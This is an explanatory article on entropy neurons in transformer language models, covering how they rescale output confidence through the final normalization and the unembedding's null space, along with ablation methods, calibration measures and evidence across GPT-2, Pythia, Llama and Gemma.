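# Entropy neurons and whether language models hold their confidence near a set point

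## How a language model's confidence is measured

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some neurons near the model's output, called entropy neurons, change how widely those probabilities spread while barely changing which token ranks first. Models also partly recover from damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled a layer midway through a 7-billion-parameter model and found that later layers restored about 70% of the score that the favoured token lost. These findings don't settle whether a model holds its confidence near a set point, a value to which it returns after a disturbance, because spare components and fixed opposing weights could produce the same results.

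### From a token to a distribution

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. It keeps a vector for each input token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, that vector is 768 numbers long. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

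Take the prompt "The capital of France is". At the position of "is", the stream begins as the embedding of that word, a vector that the model learned in training. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ then updates the state h as follows:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors and multiplies it by its own matrices. A head can therefore bring information from "France" to the position of "is". The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons and works on one position at a time.

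A neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, w_out. It takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalized stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a number, the activation n. It then adds n · w_out to the stream. The block's output is the sum of these products over all its neurons, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Training fixes w_out, so only n varies from one token to the next.

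After the last layer comes the final normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write for a state x as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here m(x) and Var(x) are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned vectors that scale and shift each entry separately. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add β. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, σ(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), and applies a learned gain. In both versions the denominator is one number for the whole vector, and it grows with the vector's length. Doubling every entry of x therefore barely changes the result, but adding length in one direction shrinks the result's components in all the other directions.

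The unembedding matrix converts the normalized vector into logits, one raw score for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logits are a sum because the residual stream is a sum. Each head and each neuron contributes its own vector times the unembedding, divided by the shared denominator. These contributions add exactly only if the denominator is held constant, as McGrath and colleagues do when they measure what each layer contributes.

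### Entropy, temperature and loss

Output entropy measures how widely a next-token distribution spreads:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Low entropy means high confidence. Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats, when all of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, changes the entropy but not the ranking of the tokens. For example, if the vocabulary held only Paris, Lyon and Rome, with logits 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 would change the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The order would stay the same, but the probability of Paris would fall from about 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy would rise.

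| Temperature | Logits after division | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

Paris leads in every row, while entropy climbs towards its ceiling of ln 3, about 1.10 nats. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive the rate of change. With β = 1/T,

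dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the distribution at that temperature. Since a variance cannot be negative, cooling never raises the entropy of a single prediction. The formula also implies that a small rescaling hardly matters when one token already holds nearly all the probability, because the variance is then close to zero.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove a result relevant to neurons that change only confidence. Apart from adding the same constant to every logit, which softmax ignores, temperature is the only linear adjustment that preserves the top choice for every possible set of logits. Their guarantee about entropy covers only one prediction at a time. When a user sets a temperature for a whole text, the model applies it separately at each step, and they construct a two-token example in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy of the complete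 text over part of the temperature range.

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 nats if the next token is Paris, and decreases it from 2.14 to 1.41 nats if it is Lyon. Whether lower confidence reduces the average loss depends on how often the favoured token is wrong.

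### Calibration

Entropy describes a single prediction and takes no account of whether it was right. Calibration needs many predictions together with their outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted answer, P̂ the probability that the predictor assigns to it and Y the true answer. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

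No finite sample can test that condition at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common measure in deep learning:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the fraction of a bin's predictions that were right, and conf is their average confidence. The next table applies the formula, with ten bins, to two invented predictors that answer the same 100 four-option questions. The first always splits its remaining probability equally among the three options it did not choose. The second is a copy of the first with all logits doubled, so it picks the same answers, and both get 68 right.

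| Predictor | Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.4–0.5 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident | 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0 for the calibrated predictor and 0.20 for the overconfident one. The calibrated predictor also has a lower average cross-entropy loss, 0.91 nats compared with 1.12, if the three rejected options are equally likely to be correct whenever the choice is wrong.

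In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimization, which pushes a model towards the responses people prefer. The model answered 62.28% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195. Fitting a single temperature lowered the ECE to 0.113 without changing the accuracy.

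A predictor can have a low ECE without being useful. Xiao and colleagues note that a model assigning 25% probability to each of four options has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a predictor that reports uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE.

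A language model's measured calibration depends on what counts as a prediction. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but begin with different tokens, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the calibration of next tokens from the calibration of answers. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, are typically calibrated on next tokens. In the paper's experiments, they were often calibrated on short answers as well, but instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration. After such training, token probabilities may not reliably indicate whether an answer is correct, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). The work on entropy neurons by Stolfo and colleagues concerns next-token distributions in models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

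### Removing a component

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they overwrite its output while the model runs, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. The result can depend on the replacement value. If a neuron's activation averages 0.5 over ordinary text and is 3.0 on the current token, replacing it with zero lowers it by 3.0, while replacing it with its average lowers it by 2.5.

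- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to 0.5, here and on every other token.
- Clipped ablation sets it to 0.5 only where it exceeds 0.5. The 3.0 becomes 0.5, but an activation of 0.1 elsewhere stays at 0.1.
- Resample ablation substitutes the value that the neuron took on some other input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect an output of zero to be neutral for the rest of the model. A component whose average output is far from zero supplies later layers with a near-constant signal. Mean ablation removes only the variation around that constant, while zero ablation removes the constant as well.

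Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that ablating a component can cause. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing adds misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replaced a component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on a task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage that the standard methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing, which is a reason for caution when a large ablation effect is the only evidence that a component matters.

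An ablation can also affect the output both directly and through later components. In the definition McGrath and colleagues use, the total effect is the change in the output when the ablation is allowed to affect everything downstream. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had in the run without the ablation. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures the direct effect of ablating a head by subtracting the head's original output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding the ablated output, so that the change cannot affect any other head or neuron.

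The two effects often differ. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes downstream have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this partial recovery self-repair.

No head or neuron comes after the last layer, but the final normalization does. Stolfo and colleagues use this to split the effect of a last-layer neuron in two. Mean-ablating neuron i changes the final state from x to

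x′ = x + (n̄_i − n_i) · w_out

where n_i is the neuron's activation and n̄_i its mean. They then compute the change in loss twice. For the total effect, LayerNorm calculates its denominator afresh from x′. For the direct effect, they freeze the denominator at its value for x. Both figures are averages of absolute changes, so tokens on which the ablation helps do not cancel those on which it hurts, and neither figure tells whether the neuron is useful. The gap between the two shows how much of the neuron's influence passes through the normalization scale.

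That scale also depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The denominator fell on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. A smaller denominator enlarges every remaining contribution, so removing a component can make a model more confident.

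## How entropy neurons change confidence without changing the prediction

GPT-2 models contain a few last-layer neurons that have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits. A last-layer neuron has no later head or neuron to influence, so these neurons seem to have no function. Training includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. Weight decay should shrink weights towards zero if they do nothing for the prediction, but these weights stayed large.

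### Discovery in GPT-2

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found such neurons while building a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron ranked among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. Multiplying these vectors by the unembedding and applying softmax gave distributions closer to uniform than those of typical neurons, so the neurons did not promote any particular topic. Katz and Belinkov named them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream. They did not intervene on the neurons, and they list the lack of causal tests as a limitation.

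In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of neuron by examining the neurons with the largest weights in replicas of GPT-2. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron that keeps them is probably important. Most of these neurons simply responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. One exception was neuron 945 of layer 23, the last layer, which had the 15th-largest weights in one replica of GPT-2 Medium. Its effect on the logits was more uniform across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it acted through the final normalization.

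To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at one value for all inputs, then repeated the run with other values. For comparison, they did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with very large weights or very uniform logit effects. As the fixed value of neuron 945 rose, the denominator of the final normalization increased sharply and the entropy of the prediction rose with it, but the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The average loss rose if the model had been underconfident beforehand and fell if it had been overconfident.

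A neuron in layer 22 had the opposite effect. Its output vector points in roughly the opposite direction to that of neuron 945, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising its activation shrank the denominator and lowered the average entropy. Gurnee and colleagues called neuron 945 an entropy neuron and the layer 22 neuron an anti-entropy neuron. They found a pair with even larger effects in a replica of GPT-2 Small, and suggested that a model may have one or more directions in its residual stream that set its overall uncertainty.

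Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that although holding an activation at an artificial value shows that the neuron can change confidence, the model may not use the neuron this way on ordinary text, where the activation may never take such values. They also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

### The null space of the unembedding

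A few months later, Stolfo and colleagues explained how a neuron can add a long vector to the residual stream but barely change the logits. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257, which is more than enough outputs for each direction in the residual stream to have its own effect on the logits, so one would expect every direction to have some effect.

Stolfo and colleagues checked this with a singular value decomposition, which factors the unembedding matrix W as

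W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each direction's singular value, listed in Σ, is the length of the logit vector produced by moving one unit in that direction. The decomposed matrix includes LayerNorm's gain γ, multiplied in beforehand, and excludes the part that raises or lowers all logits equally, since that part doesn't affect the softmax output.

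The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. A matrix's null space is the set of vectors it maps to exactly zero. These directions map to nearly zero, so Stolfo and colleagues call them an effective null space. The output vectors of the entropy neurons they examined lie almost entirely within this space.

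A vector in the effective null space still has length, and the final normalization divides by a number that depends on the length of the whole stream. The consequences are easiest to derive for RMSNorm. Split the final state x into a readable part r, which the unembedding converts into logits, and a part s in the null space:

x = r + s

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up: ‖x‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖s‖². RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square, which equals ‖x‖/√d for a vector with d entries. If W already includes the gain, the logits are

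z = W x · √d / ‖x‖ = √d · W r / √(‖r‖² + ‖s‖²)

The term W s has dropped out because W maps s to almost nothing. The length of s remains in the denominator. Compared with a state that has the same r and no null-space part, every logit is multiplied by the same factor:

c = ‖r‖ / √(‖r‖² + ‖s‖²)

This factor lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying all logits by c is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/c, so the distribution spreads out but the tokens keep their ranking. Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, derives the same result in a few lines.

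Suppose the readable part has length 10 and the null-space part has length 7.5. The total length is √(100 + 56.25) = 12.5, so c is 10/12.5 = 0.8. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for Paris, Lyon and Rome become 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The probability of Paris falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and the entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.58 nats. The table gives results for other null-space lengths, with the readable length kept at 10.

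| Null-space length | Factor c | Equivalent temperature | Probability of Paris | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 7.5 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The first 2.5 units of null-space length have little effect because, when s is short, c is approximately 1 − ‖s‖²/(2‖r‖²). Halving the length of s therefore cuts its effect to about a quarter. A neuron that works this way needs to add a lot of length, which may explain why the output weights are so large.

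The step from 7.5 to 10 raises the entropy almost four times as much as the step from 0 to 2.5, so how much a neuron can change the entropy depends on how much null-space length the stream already has. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that directions of this kind hold a substantial portion of the stream's length.

An existing null-space component also explains how a neuron can raise confidence. If a neuron with activation n and output vector w adds n·w within the null space, the new squared length there is

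‖s + n w‖² = ‖s‖² + 2n (s · w) + n²‖w‖²

When w points roughly the same way as s, a positive activation lengthens the null-space part. When w points roughly the opposite way, the middle term is negative, and a moderate activation shortens the null-space part. Starting from a length of 7.5 in the table, a neuron that adds 2.5 units along s raises the entropy from 0.58 to 0.66, while one that adds 2.5 units against s lowers it to 0.51. This fits the opposing pairs that Gurnee and colleagues found. It could also account for their exceptions, because a neuron that usually raises entropy would lower it on any token where s points the other way.

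In a real model, the ranking isn't guaranteed to stay the same. The smallest singular values are close to zero but not exactly zero, so a very long vector in the effective null space still moves the logits a little. Part of a neuron's output vector may also lie outside that space. In addition, LayerNorm adds its learned vector β after the division, so β's contribution to the logits keeps its size while everything else shrinks. If everything else shrinks enough, this could change which token comes first.

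The denominator depends only on the length of the vector. The calculation has no target entropy and doesn't compare the prediction with what came next. It gives a model a way to change its confidence, but whether earlier layers use it to correct deviations from a set point is a separate question.

### Finding entropy neurons from the weights

Researchers find candidate neurons without running the model, from the weights alone. The first measure, which Stolfo and colleagues took from Gurnee and colleagues, is the logit variance of a neuron's output vector w:

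LogitVar(w) = Var over tokens t of [ (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖) ]

Here u_t is token t's row of the unembedding, so the expression in brackets is the cosine similarity between that row and w. A neuron that promotes some tokens and suppresses others has widely differing cosines and therefore a high logit variance. If the cosines are nearly equal for all tokens, the neuron raises or lowers the logits almost uniformly, and softmax cancels most of the change. For example, the variance is 0.06 for three tokens with cosines of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and zero if all three cosines are 0.01.

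The logit variance does not depend on how large the weights are, because the formula divides by ‖w‖. Stolfo and colleagues therefore plotted it against the weight norm, ‖w‖, for neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and picked out six with a large norm and a very low variance.

Their second measure, written ρ, is the fraction of a neuron's output that lies in the effective null space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

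V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values. If w has length 5 and its component in the null space has length 4, ρ is 0.8. In GPT-2 Small, with k = 12, a randomly chosen direction would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.13.

There is no agreed value of k. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 directions in GPT-2 Small and 40, about 1% of the total, in Llama 2 7B. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for the drop in singular values and chose 40 directions in GPT-2 Small and 96 in Llama-3-8B. With 40 directions in GPT-2 Small, the ρ of a random direction rises to about 0.23, so the two papers' values of ρ are not directly comparable.

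The rules for choosing neurons also differ. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons with low logit variance and high ρ, ignoring the norm. They tried to pick as few as possible and ended up with 0.7 to 2 per thousand last-layer neurons, such as 12 in Microsoft's Phi-1.5. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, kept the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms, then took the ten with the lowest logit variance. This procedure returns ten neurons even for a model with no distinct group of entropy neurons. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which presents a way to estimate a model's uncertainty when it answers from retrieved documents, also defines entropy neurons by a large norm and a near-uniform effect on the logits.

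### Freezing the normalization

A neuron's weights can show that it is built to act through the normalization. To test whether it does so on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's total effect on the loss with its direct effect, which they measured with LayerNorm's denominator frozen. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time on 100 passages of 256 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web text.

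Freezing the denominator should remove a neuron's effect if the neuron acts only by rescaling the stream, but should make little difference if it acts by promoting particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues compared their six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from GPT-2 Small. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

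They express the result as 1 − DE/TE, where DE is the direct effect and TE is the total effect. For example, if replacing a neuron's activation changes the loss by 0.010 nats on average, and by 0.002 with the denominator frozen, the value is 0.8. They treat this as the share of the effect that passes through the normalization, but it is only loosely a share because both effects are averages of absolute changes. If the direct effect and the rescaling push the loss in opposite directions, freezing the denominator can increase the neuron's effect and make the value negative.

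Stolfo and colleagues chose the ratio over the size of the normalization effect itself because a neuron that strongly promotes a single token can also have a long output vector, which changes the denominator as a side effect. The ratio separates such a neuron from one whose influence comes mostly from rescaling.

The random neurons are a somewhat weak comparison, because most of them have ordinary weights. A stricter test would compare the entropy neurons with others of the same norm. However, Stolfo and colleagues also plotted ρ against the mediated share for the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small's last layer, and the neurons with the most output in the null space had the largest share. The result is also not circular, because the researchers chose the six neurons from their weights before measuring the neurons' effects on text.

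The experiment is also evidence that these neurons do not add a constant bias. If an activation never varied, replacing it with its mean would change nothing. This replacement had measurable effects for the six neurons, so their activations vary from token to token, and the variation affects the loss. Some of the always-active neurons that Katz and Belinkov saw in earlier layers may still behave as a constant, since Stolfo and colleagues examined only the last layer.

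In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated last-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the most probable token changed. Ablating one group of neurons, whose effects all depended on the normalization, shifted the entropy but hardly ever changed the most probable token.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later found a similar effect in GPT-2 Medium, where removing the three strongest entropy neurons changed entropy far more than loss.

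### Differences between models

Entropy neurons acted less through the normalization in some model families than in others. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, about 80% of their effect on the loss passed through the normalization. In Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Google's Gemma 2B, only 30% to 40% did, and more than half of the effect remained when Stolfo and colleagues held the normalization scale fixed. All of these models had some neurons that put most of their output into the effective null space, but describing those neurons as temperature controls is much less accurate for Pythia and Gemma than for GPT-2.

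The samples were also smaller for the larger models. Stolfo and colleagues used 100 passages for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, 50 for Phi-2, and 30 (7,680 tokens) for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. They suggest that architecture and training settings explain the differences between model families, and investigated one setting, dropout.

Dropout sets a random selection of a vector's entries to zero at each training step. A model therefore can't rely on any single entry, which encourages it to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues expected this redundancy to produce a null space in the unembedding. For example, if two entries of the residual stream always have the same value, the unembedding can use only their sum, so their difference doesn't affect the prediction. A component that raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount would then make the residual stream vector longer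 without changing the logits.

One experiment compared two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. Dropout therefore enlarged the part of the residual stream that has little effect on the logits.

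Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because it concerns the unembedding and does not count entropy neurons in the two versions. The settings that Gurnee and colleagues list are consistent with the inference, since their GPT-2 replicas used a dropout rate of 0.1 and the standard Pythia 160M used none. Those models also differ in their training text and in how they represent token position, so the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia may have other causes. Stolfo and colleagues say that models trained without dropout may still have entropy neurons.

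Llama-3-8B also departs from the original description in the norms of these neurons. In GPT-2, the neurons with low logit variance and high ρ have large norms, but Tighidet and colleagues found that such neurons in Llama-3-8B have lower norms than the rest of the layer. This weakens the argument that the neurons are probably useful because training kept their norms large despite weight decay. They could still matter, because the length a neuron adds is its activation multiplied by its norm, and a large activation can make up for a small norm. Selecting for large norms could also miss them.

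Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the prediction stays the same when entropy neurons change. They gave five models prompts containing a false statement followed by its opening words, such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". They classified each answer as coming from the prompt, from what the model had learned in training, or from neither. The models always chose the most probable token, so a change in temperature alone would have left every answer the same.

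Replacing the activations of all selected entropy neurons with their means changed the predicted class in 0.1% to 1.0% of cases, depending on the model. Ordinary changes in these neurons' activations therefore rarely change the prediction when they change the model's confidence.

Larger changes to entropy neurons' activations can change the prediction. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons to three standard deviations above their means, or to the highest value observed if that was lower, 7.8% of answers changed class in GPT-2 and 99.5% in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no added vector β, so rescaling alone cannot explain its result. At those activations, the ten or so neurons together must change the relative sizes of the logits. Entropy neurons therefore leave the ranking unchanged only within a limited range of activations, which depends on the model.

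### After instruction-tuning and in newer models

Instruction-tuning can damage a model's calibration, and changes to entropy neurons are an obvious possible cause. Du and colleagues looked for such changes in three model families by selecting ten entropy neurons in base models and in further-trained versions of the same models.

| Base model | Compared with | Entropy neurons in common, out of 10 |
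|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction-tuned version | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned version | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Version fine-tuned on example answers | 10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Instruction-tuned version | 9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Version fine-tuned on example answers | 8 |

The neurons shared by the base and tuned models also kept nearly the same relation between norm and logit variance. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why the tuned models differ in confidence from the base models. Their measurements support only the narrower conclusion that further training leaves these neurons' output weights mostly unchanged. A neuron with the same output weights can still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more or less strongly, and they did not measure activations or ablate the neurons. Their selection rule also requires a large norm. If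 Llama 3.1 8B resembles Llama-3-8B, where the best candidates have low norms, the rule may have picked the wrong neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The strongest support from a different method comes from Sun and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders instead of starting from neurons. These networks learn to rebuild a model's internal state from a large set of learned features, or latents, with only a few active at a time. Each latent has a direction in the residual stream. They examined the autoencoder for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and measured how much of each latent's input weights lay in the ten directions with the smallest singular values.

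The measure was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents. Three quarters of the rest were dense, meaning they were active on more than a tenth of tokens, whereas a typical latent is rarely active. These few latents made up 40% of all the dense ones. They would be hard to interpret from the words they respond to, because their activations follow no obvious pattern in the text.

Sun and colleagues then removed the information along the directions of the latents closest to the null space and compared the change in entropy with that for 50 random latents. Some null-space latents shifted the entropy much more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. It forms a pair with another latent that points in nearly the opposite direction, and their combined activation correlated strongly with the model's output entropy. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but by much less when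 Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale.

This is the same test that Stolfo and colleagues applied to neurons, but it measures entropy instead of loss, and it points to the same mechanism. It also suggests that the mechanism belongs to a direction in the stream that several components can add to, as Gurnee and colleagues had proposed. The two papers are not fully independent, since Alessandro Stolfo and Ben Wu worked on both. The result is still informative because the earlier Gemma model was one of those in which individual neurons had shown only a modest effect through the normalization.

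Removing some of the null-space latents barely changed entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track other signals, such as the one behind attention sinks, where attention heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have nothing to contribute. A high ρ alone therefore doesn't show that a component regulates confidence.

The base models in which these researchers tested the mechanism, or looked for it in the weights, all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest have about 8 billion parameters. None of these studies replicates the result in a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the share of the effect that passes through the normalization in current models remains unknown.

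## What makes entropy neurons activate

An entropy neuron's effect on confidence at a given token depends on its activation, which depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A model could hold its confidence near a set point only if some component responded to confidence or to a signal that tracks it, so it matters what activates these neurons. Most of the evidence on this comes from text that repeats itself.

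### Induction

If a passage contains "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again, "Smith" is a good guess for the next token. Researchers call this kind of continuation induction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers carry it out:

1. At the first "Smith", the head in the earlier layer copies in information about the previous token, so this position now carries a mark that means "comes after Mr."
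2. At the second "Mr.", the head in the later layer searches for a position with that mark and attends to "Smith".
3. The later head copies what it finds, which raises the logit of "Smith".

The later head is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues define by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second half well must be copying from the first.

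Researchers find such heads by scoring every head in a model for prefix matching. The online journal Transformer Circuits Thread defines one measure, the induction score, as a head's average attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests an architecture with a separate copying head. It counts 13 to 15 heads with a score above 0.3 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, and still describes induction heads as a central copying mechanism.

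Copying tends to make a model very confident, but the guess can be wrong, since a different name may follow the second "Mr."

### Repeated passages in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues made 200-token inputs by duplicating 100-token passages of web text. They report using 100 inputs in the main text of their paper and 500 in the appendix. GPT-2 Small's average loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half of the input, where the model could copy the first half. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B, entropy neurons showed some of the largest changes of any neurons in the last layer.

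To measure the effect of these changes, Stolfo and colleagues clipped one neuron's activation at a time during the repeat to its average from the first half. Neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer) had the largest effect. Clipping it lowered entropy during the repeat by up to 70%, so its extra activation had been making the model much less certain.

Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two make the model more confident during a repeat. Entropy neurons therefore don't all change the model's confidence in the same direction when it copies.

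Exact 100-token repeats are rare in ordinary text, so Stolfo and colleagues also collected 1,000 web passages in which a six-token sequence occurred twice. The activations changed less than in the artificial inputs. Neuron 11.2378 still had the largest effect, and clipping it lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

Neuron 11.2870 also raises entropy, but it fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repeat and then declines, while 11.2378 stays active. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that 11.2870 adds uncertainty at the start, when a single matching "Mr." is weak evidence that "Smith" will follow.

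### Hedging

Stolfo and colleagues call the function of neuron 11.2378 hedging. On ordinary web text, they compared the loss on each token with and without clipping. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct, but reduced it by much more when the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but a different token followed. The neuron was active there and limited the spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

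The trade is uneven because the loss, −ln p, changes slowly when p is near 1 and very quickly when p is near 0. If only two tokens are plausible and the favoured one leads by 6 logits, a neuron that multiplies all logits by 0.8 reduces the lead to 4.8.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the favoured token (logits) | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Its probability | 0.9975 | 0.9918 |
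| Loss if it is right (nats) | 0.0025 | 0.0082 |
| Loss if it is wrong (nats) | 6.00 | 4.81 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.017 | 0.047 |

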